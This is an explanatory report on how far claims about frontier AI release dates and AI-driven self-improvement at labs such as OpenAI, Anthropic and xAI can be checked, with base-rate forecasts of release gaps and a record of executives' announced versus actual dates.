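# How reliably frontier AI release dates and self-improvement claims can be verified

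## What is being claimed, and what would verify it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the companies best known for building such models, and they often make public statements about what they will build next. Some of these statements are about when the next leading model will come out, and others are about how much a company's current models help its staff build the next ones.

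The idea behind the claims about method dates from the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the main reason why outsiders want to check such claims. AI research could speed up enormously inside the companies while the public sees almost nothing until the resulting systems are put to use.

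### From a finished training run to general availability

A training run ends with a set of numbers, the model's weights, on the company's own computers. What happens next is a business decision. The usual stages are these, though a company can skip one, change the order or stop at any point:

- Internal use: the company's staff work with the model and nobody else does. A trained model at this stage is an internal model.
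- Limited access: the company lets in outsiders of its choice, such as safety testers, partner firms or government bodies.
- App: the public can use the model in a consumer product, often with paying subscribers ahead of everyone else.
- API (application programming interface): outside developers can call the model from their own software.
- Open weights: the company publishes the weights themselves, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

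"Release" can refer to any stage after the first, so here it means the first day on which a stated group of outside users can use the model. Suppose a company gives access to forty partner firms on 3 March, app subscribers on 10 March and developers on 21 April. A prediction of release "by 5 March" would be correct only for the partner firms. Forecasting sites deal with this through resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a question resolves yes or no.

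Internal use is the stage that matters most for self-improvement and the hardest to observe. Toner and colleagues report that researchers often begin working with new models before the public can. OpenAI, for example, reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4. Some models may never be released. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who took a clear position on what companies would do with a model able to speed up AI research, half expected the companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release.

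Their reasons for secrecy were mostly commercial. In 12 of the interviews, they said that releasing a model helps competitors, and in 10 that computing power used to serve customers cannot run experiments. Six raised the spread of dangerous or valuable capabilities, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. Ten gave a reason to release models, which is that investors want to see revenue. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the reasons deserve more weight than the percentages.

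Outsiders sometimes use indirect signs to estimate when a lab began using a model internally. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, looked at a chart showing that daily AI spending per researcher at OpenAI rose from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. His "best guess" was that staff had gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This inference is reasonable, but a change in spending limits could produce the same curve.

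### One term, several meanings

Companies do not agree on what recursive self-improvement is. A September 2026 Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that some count any AI contribution to improving models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously. Under the loose definition, the process began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute described the strict version, in which an AI designs its successor, that successor designs another, and so on.

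The company statements in the same report fall at different points between these two. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok that "every successive model is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has described a goal of AI "within limits", without high degrees of autonomy. Nobody could rank the four companies from these statements, because the companies are measuring or promising different things.

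The same confusion can make two companies appear to contradict each other. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic wrote that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist, as Der Spiegel (2026) reported. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full" recursive self-improvement only for systems that can build their own successors entirely, and today's systems could show early signs of that ability without having it.

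In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. It is strong when a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. He also uses the distinction to argue against banning the use of AI in AI research. That conclusion suits his employer, but the distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the policy.

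### The ladder of self-improvement claims

Between weak and strong recursion there is room for several separate claims. In rising order of strength:

1. Code: AI writes much of the company's code.
2. Uplift: AI raises a researcher's output. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it.
3. Acceleration: AI speeds up the company's progress as a whole.
4. Supervised lead: AI leads research tasks while people supervise.
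5. Autonomous successor: AI builds the next model alone.

Evidence that AI has reached one rung does not show that it has reached the next. Many researchers think that progress on the lower rungs will carry over to the higher ones, and they may be right about the future. In 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, participants described a path from coding help to autonomous research, and one said that a model very good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". A hypothetical case for each step shows how inferring present capabilities this way fails.

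**From code to uplift.** A researcher spends 40% of her time on code and the rest on reading, planning and interpreting results. AI makes her coding eight times as fast and helps with nothing else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, works through this kind of case in a note of July 2026. METR (2026) borrows a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

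$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here Y is research output, q_n the quantity of code, q_o the quantity of everything else, and β the share of time that goes to coding. The researcher's uplift is 8 to the power 0.4, or about 2.3. This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for limited thinking. If every project instead needs a fixed amount of both, a ten-hour project still takes six hours of thinking plus half an hour of coding, and her uplift is only about 1.5. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

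Uplift has more than one definition. Suppose the researcher now makes thirty charts a day because AI makes them almost effortless. Making them by hand would take her a week, but without AI she wouldn't have made them at all. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks (what she did before AI), uplift in value, and uplift on new tasks (what she does now), and gives reasons to expect the old-task figure to be the lowest and the new-task figure the highest. Two colleagues with the same experience can therefore give very different honest answers to a survey if they use different definitions.

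**From uplift to acceleration.** If a lab's researchers double their output, they might design 100 experiments a week instead of 50. But if the computing cluster can still run only 50, most of the gain waits in a queue. Toner and colleagues connect this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less once other parts limit its speed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) names three factors that determine how much AI accelerates research in any field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

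Researchers can adapt to bottlenecks. If they have 100 experiment designs but can run only 50, they can choose the best 50, or use their spare time to make experiments more efficient. Experts disagree mainly about how far such adaptation can go, and the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe did not settle the question. Some participants expected each gain to help remove the next bottleneck, until productivity reached 10, 100 or 1,000 times the human level. Others expected progress to level off even as automation spread, or expected people to keep finding new work that AI could not yet do. New data may not resolve the disagreement, because optimists can treat any bottleneck as temporary and sceptics can treat each automated task as an easy one that comes before progress stalls.

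Acceleration and supervised lead are only loosely in order as levels of AI involvement, and each needs its own evidence. A lab could cut the time between model generations from twelve months to six because AI assistants fix bugs, answer questions and watch training runs overnight, while people still frame and direct every research task, so AI leads none of them. AI could also lead a quarter of all tasks, every one of them routine, at a lab whose pace has not changed.

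AI can lead most of the research for a new model and still be unable to build one without people. If a model requires 100 research tasks and AI leads 95, it still can't be completed until people do the other five, which include choosing what to train for and deciding whether a good test score reflects real ability or a flaw in the test. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, made a broader objection in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, arguing that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. The gap between leading most of the research and working without people is also hard to measure. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, the two most demanding kinds of research work.

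### The comparison nobody can observe

Thousands of people can verify a release date by checking whether subscribers can select the model that day. They may still disagree about which users need to have access or which model counts, so good resolution criteria specify both in advance.

Claims of acceleration are harder to verify, and they have two parts. The first is the ratio of the current pace of capability progress to the pace in a stated earlier period. Anyone with scores for enough models can estimate this ratio, but the result depends on which models are included. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's speed-up is clear only when the data include its unreleased internal models. A company that holds models back can make its progress look slower to outsiders than it is.

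The second part is AI-attributable acceleration, the share of the speed-up that would vanish if researchers had no AI help. Suppose a lab's models gained 10 points on some capability index in the baseline year and 20 points this year, an acceleration of 2. Over the same period, the lab also hired staff and bought chips. If it would have gained 14 points this year without AI, AI accounts for six of the ten extra points, but if it would have gained 19, AI accounts for only one. The published scores are the same in both cases, and the gain the lab would have made without AI can't be observed.

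Researchers have only imperfect substitutes for the missing year. They can assign tasks at random to people with and without AI, which measures uplift on those tasks but not the pace of a company. Toner and colleagues cite a study showing that AI can slow developers down in some cases. Researchers can also compare the company with its own past, but then they have to account for every other change. Ball points to one easily missed change, a large increase in labs' inference compute (the computing power used to run finished models rather than train new ones). Whether a thousand extra AI agents count as "help from AI" or "more spending on chips" depends partly on how those terms are defined.

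They can also ask staff to imagine the missing year. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, but METR's review (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions, framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Full access to the data does not remove the problem either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who can see data that outsiders lack, wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (statement printed in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

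### Five questions for every case

1. What quantity does the speaker claim?
2. Against what baseline?
3. Who holds the data?
4. Who checked it?
5. What does the speaker gain if people believe it?

A release date claim is about the day a model becomes available to a particular group of users. Anyone can check it against the calendar, because the data will be public. The motive for making the claim takes more thought, since an early date can keep customers from leaving and investors interested.

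Self-improvement claims take more work to verify, beginning with identifying what is being measured. OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, as Fortune (2026) reported. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly treats this figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which leaves open how many researchers those agents could replace. The figure therefore does not establish an uplift of three or four. Claims can also differ because they use different baselines. A lab whose AI gave an uplift of 1.5 last year and gives 3 this year can truthfully announce that AI has tripled its output compared with using no AI, or doubled it compared with using last year's AI.

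The company nearly always holds the data. What outsiders know about how far AI has automated AI research depends on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases". Even Anthropic's formal risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey answers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside the labs, but it still chooses which figures to publish.

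An outside reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion without accepting the evidence offered for it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in that February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that a third party run such surveys, in a standard form across companies.

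The checker's relationship to the company also matters. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes METR's later assessment inside Anthropic as "commissioned" by the company, which suggests a fee. METR takes none, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its dependence on that access is a more serious limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis.

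Salvaggio discusses Anthropic's claims alongside its planned share offering, which aimed at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company selling shares benefits from appearing to progress quickly. But a company that has promised stricter safeguards once progress passes a threshold also has a reason to appear slow, and METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration under way at the time. These motives are a good reason to want outside evidence, but they don't show whether a claim is wrong or in which direction.

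## Estimating the next release date from past OpenAI releases

Outsiders can estimate a company's next release date from its past releases. If OpenAI has usually released a new flagship (its most capable model) every two or three months, a sensible first guess is that the next one will come two or three months after the last. Forecasters call such a figure a base rate, which is how often, or after how long, similar events happened before. They call that set of past events the reference class.

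OpenAI releases models often enough for the method to work at all. The series below starts with GPT-5 and ends with GPT-6 Astra.

| Flagship | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

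Five of the six dates come from OpenAI's pages: *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025), *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) and, for the last two models, the dated list of releases on its research site. The GPT-5.4 date comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article published on the day of the launch. The five gaps between releases total 392 days, for a mean of 78.4 days.

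### A forecast for 31 October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The simplest estimate, made that day, of the chance of another flagship release by 31 October is the share of past gaps between releases that were 58 days or shorter. Two of the five were (49 and 56 days), which gives 40%.

This count is easy to understand, but a small change in the deadline can change the estimate a lot. If the deadline were three days earlier, on 28 October, it would be 55 days away. The 56-day gap would no longer qualify, and the estimate would fall from 40% to 20%, although three days make little difference to what OpenAI can finish.

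A formula avoids the jumps at the price of an assumption. Assume that the chance of a release is the same every day, however long ago the last one was. If the mean gap is m days, the daily chance is about 1/m, which here is 1 in 78.4, or 1.3%. The chance that a given day passes without a release is then 98.7%, and the chance that t days in a row do so is that number multiplied by itself t times. This is very close to e^(−t/m), so the chance of at least one release within t days is

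$$P = 1 - e^{-t/m}$$

With t = 58 and m = 78.4, the chance of a release by the deadline is about 52%. It is above half even though the deadline falls well short of the mean gap, because a constant daily chance produces many short gaps and a few very long ones that pull up the mean. If the daily chance were constant, half of all gaps would be shorter than 54 days.

The series leaves out GPT-5.1. Its release date, 12 November 2025, is less reliable than the others because it comes from an informal table in *GPT-5.6 Release Preview*, a post by DrMBL on a developer site. Adding GPT-5.1 splits the 126-day gap into 97 and 29 days. Three of the six gaps (50%) are then short enough, the mean falls to 65.3 days, and the formula gives 59%.

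The formula uses only the mean gap between releases, which is the total time divided by the number of gaps. An error in the exact day of GPT-5.1 would therefore not change the 59%, but leaving GPT-5.1 out of the series would, because there would be one fewer gap.

### When days pass without a release

A forecaster who made this estimate on 3 September should revise it as October approaches. This is easy under a constant rate, because the probability depends only on the number of days left, not on the time already spent waiting. The formula gives 32% on 1 October, with 30 days left, and 11% on 22 October, with nine days left.

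To update the count, the forecaster drops every past gap that the current wait has matched or exceeded, then calculates the share of the remaining gaps that ended by day 58, which is 31 October. On 1 October the wait reaches 28 days. All five past gaps were longer, so the estimate stays at 40%. On 22 October the wait reaches 49 days, which rules out the 49-day gap. One of the four remaining gaps ended by day 58, so the estimate falls to 25%.

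The wait since 3 September is also evidence about how fast OpenAI releases flagships. On 1 October, a forecaster knows only that this gap will be longer than 28 days, which statisticians call a censored observation. Leaving it out biases the estimate, because long gaps are more likely than short ones to be still open on any given day. Treating it as a finished 28-day gap is worse, because the mean would fall to 70 days and the forecaster would conclude from four weeks without a release that OpenAI had sped up.

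Under a constant rate, the right treatment is to add the open days to the total time without adding anything to the number of gaps:

$$m = \frac{392 + 28}{5} = 84 \text{ days}$$

The forecast for the remaining 30 days then falls from 32% to 30%. By 22 October the mean is 88.2 days and the forecast is 10% instead of 11%. The correction is small because the wait is short compared with the record of past releases. If OpenAI went a year without releasing a flagship, the estimated mean would rise to 151 days.

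### How much five gaps can support

Five gaps are too few for a precise estimate. If releases come at a constant rate, a total of 392 days over five gaps gives a 95% confidence interval of 38 to 241 days for the true mean gap. The chance of a release within 58 days could then be anywhere from 21% to 78%. The simple count is even less precise, since two out of five is compatible with a true share of between 5% and 85%. Including GPT-5.1 adds a sixth gap but narrows the ranges only slightly, to 28% to 82% for the formula and 12% to 88% for the count.

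A forecaster still has to give one number. A common way to allow for the uncertainty is to average the forecast over all possible rates, giving more weight to rates that fit the five gaps well. If the forecaster starts with no preference between fast and slow rates on a logarithmic scale, the result is

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{392}{392 + 58}\right)^5 \approx 50\%$$

Not knowing the true rate makes a difference of only about two percentage points here. Assuming the rate is constant matters much more.

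### Testing the constant rate

If the daily chance of a release never changed, the gaps between releases would have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. The five OpenAI gaps are much more even than that, with a standard deviation of 30 days and a mean of 78. Five pieces cut at random from 392 days would be at least this even only about 3% of the time, measured by the sum of their squared lengths. With GPT-5.1 included, the figure is 1.6%.

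In practice, the formula works poorly for short gaps between releases. It gives a 46% chance of a new flagship within 48 days of the last one, but none of the five gaps was that short. A likely reason is that training, testing and marketing a model take time, and a company gains little by replacing a flagship it has just launched.

However, some of this evenness comes from the choice of models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant only two days before GPT-5.4. Leaving out such models because they are not considered flagships removes short gaps and makes the rest look regular. If GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex are included, the standard deviation is still 30 days but the mean is only 49, a ratio much closer to what a constant rate would produce.

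One alternative is to fit a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithms of the gaps. It allows gaps to cluster around a typical length, which makes very short gaps unlikely. Its forecast for 31 October is 25%, less than half the constant-rate forecast from the same five gaps. Adding GPT-5.1 to the data raises the lognormal forecast to 46%. The table uses the original five gaps to compare how each method's forecast changes as time passes without a release.

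| Forecast made on | Days left | Count of past gaps | Constant rate, open gap included | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 58 | 40% | 52% | 25% |
| 1 October | 30 | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 22 October | 9 | 25% | 10% | 14% |

The constant-rate forecast drops sharply during September, while the lognormal forecast stays the same because four weeks without a release were already very likely under that curve.

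Releases could also be speeding up, which would make the older gaps misleading. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, called the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 "an extremely fast turnaround" and linked it to competition for business customers. The gaps themselves are weak evidence of a trend, since the first three shortened steadily (126, 84 and 49 days) but the next two were 77 and 56 days. Of the 120 possible orders of these five gaps, 14 decline at least as consistently as this one, so chance alone would produce such a pattern about 12% of the time. If the trend is real, using only the last three gaps gives a mean of 60.7 days and a constant-rate forecast of 62%.

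### What counts as a new flagship

OpenAI did not release a new Astra model by 31 October. Reuters reported in late September that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests. According to its own list, OpenAI did release GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a version of GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users on 7 October, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

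Whether the forecast question resolves yes or no therefore depends on its wording:

- "A model with a higher version number than GPT-6" resolves yes on 29 September, after 26 days.
- "A new Astra model" resolves no.
- "A new flagship" resolves no on a strict reading, but someone could dispute it.

A forecasting question that uses the name Sol could be disputed, because the name's meaning has changed. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called Sol "our flagship model", but by September Sol was the name of a cheaper tier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* reserves "the most demanding and important projects" for Astra, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. If someone had written a question in July about "the next Sol model", meaning the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra would not have counted, and the question would have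 resolved yes on 22 September for a lesser model. It is safer to describe the flagship by its position, for example as a model that OpenAI presents as its most capable for general work.

A forecast also needs to specify which users must have access before a model counts as released. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on 23 April and to developers through the API a day later, a difference that hardly matters for a forecast in months. The choice matters more for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, 13 days before general release. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model went to "a limited set of organizations" on its first day, with ChatGPT subscribers to follow over the coming days.

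The series above therefore mixes two definitions of a release date, using the general release for GPT-5.6 and the limited release for GPT-6 Astra. Dating both by the first announced access for outside customers changes the last two gaps from 77 and 56 days to 64 and 69. The mean stays the same, so the formula still gives 52%, but the share of gaps that are short enough falls from two in five (40%) to one in five (20%).

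Other choices of reference class change the forecast more. The table shows the result of each for the same question, whether a release will come within 58 days of 3 September.

| Releases that count | Mean gap | Gaps of 58 days or less | Constant-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six flagships | 78.4 days | 2 of 5 | 52% |
| The same, dated by first outside access | 78.4 days | 1 of 5 | 52% |
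| The six without GPT-5.4 | 98 days | 1 of 4 | 45% |
| The six plus GPT-5.1 | 65.3 days | 3 of 6 | 59% |
| The six plus GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.3 Instant | 49 days | 6 of 8 | 69% |
| Whole-number generations only (GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6) | about 21 months | 0 of 2 | 9% |

Each of these rows is plausible. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of business customers, counts three new model families that year (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6) and leaves out GPT-5.4. The last row would suit a question about GPT-7. When GPT-5 came out, AP (2025) measured the wait from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and ignored the releases in between.

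A forecaster should choose the row that matches the question before looking at the percentages. There are so many defensible reference classes that someone who wants a high or low number can easily find one that produces it.

Specific news can also outweigh any base rate. Before late September, a forecaster who knew that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October had good reason to estimate a probability well above 52%. After the Reuters report, the chance of a new Astra by 31 October was small, which forecasters could not have learned from the gaps between past releases.

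### The series after GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model reached paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on the same day as developers using the API, so the choice of user group matters less for dating this release.

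The sixth gap between releases was 75 days, very close to the mean of the first five, and the mean of all six is 77.8 days. The assumption that releases happen at random at a constant rate now fits worse than before. If it were true, six gaps this even would occur only about 1% of the time, compared with 3% for the original five.

The outcome of the 31 October question is much weaker evidence of which method is better. A "no" was only about 1.6 times as likely under the lognormal forecast of 25% as under the constant-rate forecast of 52%, and the evidence is weaker still because a safety decision about one particular model helped to produce the result. Judging the methods properly would take dozens of such questions.

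The two methods disagree much more about short waits. Suppose someone asked on 17 November whether OpenAI would release another flagship by the end of the year, 44 days later. The constant rate gives a 43% chance, while the lognormal curve gives 6%. None of the six past gaps was that short, so the constant rate may overestimate the chance of another release soon after the last one. Two weeks into that wait, all the replacements OpenAI recommended for its retiring models were from the GPT-6.2 generation or older, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

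### Anthropic's Opus models as a reference class

There are so few gaps between OpenAI releases that one might add data from a competitor, and Anthropic's Opus models are an obvious choice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), published on 24 November 2025, called the model "our new flagship model". Versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 followed, then Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026).

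On 3 September 2026, the Anthropic series had four finished gaps totalling 242 days and one gap that had been open for 41 days. Dividing all 283 days by the four finished gaps gives a mean of 70.8 days. If OpenAI released flagships at that pace, the chance of a release within 58 days would be 56%, close to the 52% from OpenAI's own record. The open gap ended after 60 days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). That lowered the mean to 60.4 days and raised the 58-day forecast to 62%.

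The time between Opus releases has also varied. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 with advanced math, coding capabilities* (2026) dates Anthropic's previous release, Opus 4.7, to a week before 23 April. The two gaps between Opus releases up to 4.7 averaged about 72 days, and the next two averaged about 50.

A more serious problem is that Opus stopped being Anthropic's top tier during the period. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as nearly as capable as its Claude Fable 5 at half the price. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) calls its new top model. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Anthropic had also described Opus 5.5 at its launch as "the new leading model", so a question about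 Anthropic's "leading model" could have caused the same argument as one about OpenAI's "flagship".

From the summer of 2026, Opus is a better match for OpenAI's Sol than for Astra. Sol models came out on 9 July, 22 September, 29 September and 17 November, with gaps of 75, 7 and 49 days, or about 44 on average. Fable is the closer comparison for forecasting the next Astra. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1, which 9to5Mac dates to 1 September, and the two Astra models came out 75 days apart.

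## GPT-5 and Grok 5: announced dates, market prices and actual dates

A base rate uses only past releases, but executives also announce when their next model will come out. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave vague timeframes for GPT-5, and it was released within them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, set deadlines for Grok 5 that year and missed two of them. The model was still unreleased on 10 November 2026.

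### GPT-5 in "months"

Altman posted a roadmap on X on 12 February 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes its main points. Under this plan, OpenAI would first release GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion. GPT-5 would follow as a single system combining the GPT models with the o-series models, which reason at length before answering. The newest o-series model, o3, would become part of GPT-5 and would not be released separately.

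When someone asked for the release dates of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, Altman answered "weeks / months". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in a matter of months, GPT-4.5 within weeks* (2025) reported this as weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5, which is the natural reading. Fortune (2025) applied the whole phrase to GPT-5, so its readers could reasonably have expected the model in March.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, on 27 February 2025, 15 days after the roadmap. Two former employees told Fortune that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but that the model never showed the broad jump in ability the name required. If they are right, OpenAI could have released a "GPT-5" that February by keeping the name.

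On 4 April Altman announced a "change of plans" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI would release o3 separately after all, along with the smaller o4-mini, "probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* gives his three reasons: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, combining everything had turned out harder than expected, and the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. The second reason is the most informative because the February roadmap had promised that combination.

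| Date of statement | Statement | Implied date | Actual date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 in "weeks" | By about mid-April | 27 February | None |
| 12 February 2025 | GPT-5 in "months" | Mid-April or later | 7 August | None |
| 4 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini in "a couple of weeks" | About 18 April | 16 April | None |
| 4 April 2025 | GPT-5 in "a few months" | July to September | 7 August | None |

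The last column makes Altman look more reliable than he was. GPT-5 came out 176 days after the roadmap, which was 12 weeks late if "months" meant three, but within five days of the target if it meant six. Altman's "change of plans" shows there was a delay, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure it because he had never given a date.

### Grok 5 by the end of the year

Musk gave his first deadline for Grok 5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote on X that Grok 5 would be out "before the end of this year", as International Business Times UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* records. In mid-November, at a Baron Capital investment conference, he said the model was already in training and xAI was aiming to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

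That quarter also passed without a release. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish article published around SpaceX's stock market listing in mid-2026, reported that Musk had not mentioned a launch date since November. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, so investors were buying shares in a company whose next major AI model had no public release date.

A new target of the end of 2026, after Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, appeared that summer, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. CometAPI is a weaker source than Musk's own posts, and it has commercial reasons to write about a coming model. It also reports that Grok 5 was in training, but Musk had already said that in November 2025, so outsiders can infer very little about a model's release date from the fact that it is in training.

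In September 2026 xAI's newest model was still Grok 4.7. In his next statement, on 10 November, Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed" Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* notes that he offered no independent test results to support the prediction. He was predicting performance rather than promising a release, but if xAI needs until January or February to make Grok 5 better than Opus 5.5, a launch by the end of December is unlikely.

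The smaller Grok models came out closer to their dates:

- **Grok 3.** Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024 that it would be available that year "if we're lucky", according to All Global News' *XAI AI Model Delay*, an unsigned web article. xAI released it in February 2025.
- **Grok 4.5.** On 25 May 2026 Musk said that a model called V9-Medium would be out in two to three weeks, as Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks*, a post on a vendor's blog, reported. xAI built Grok 4.5 on that model and released it on 8 July, the date of Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
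- **Grok 4.6.** In July Musk promised it for August, as Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch* reported, and xAI released it on 12 August, the date of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).
- **Grok 4.7.** Musk promised it for 12 September, then said it might need a few more days. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives the likely cause. During training, xAI had penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and did not check its work carefully.

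The table puts all of Musk's dates together. For Grok 5 it counts the delay up to 10 November 2026.

| Date of statement | Statement | Implied date | Actual date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok 3 in 2024 | 31 December 2024 | February 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| 7 August 2025 | Grok 5 before the end of the year | 31 December 2025 | Unreleased | At least 314 days |
| Mid-November 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter | 31 March 2026 | Unreleased | At least 224 days |
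| 25 May 2026 | V9-Medium in two to three weeks | 15 June 2026 | 8 July 2026, as Grok 4.5 | 23 days |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.6 in August | 31 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |
| Summer 2026 | Grok 5 before the end of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Unreleased | Not yet due |
| Before 12 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 on 12 September | 12 September 2026 | After 14 September 2026 | At least 2 days |
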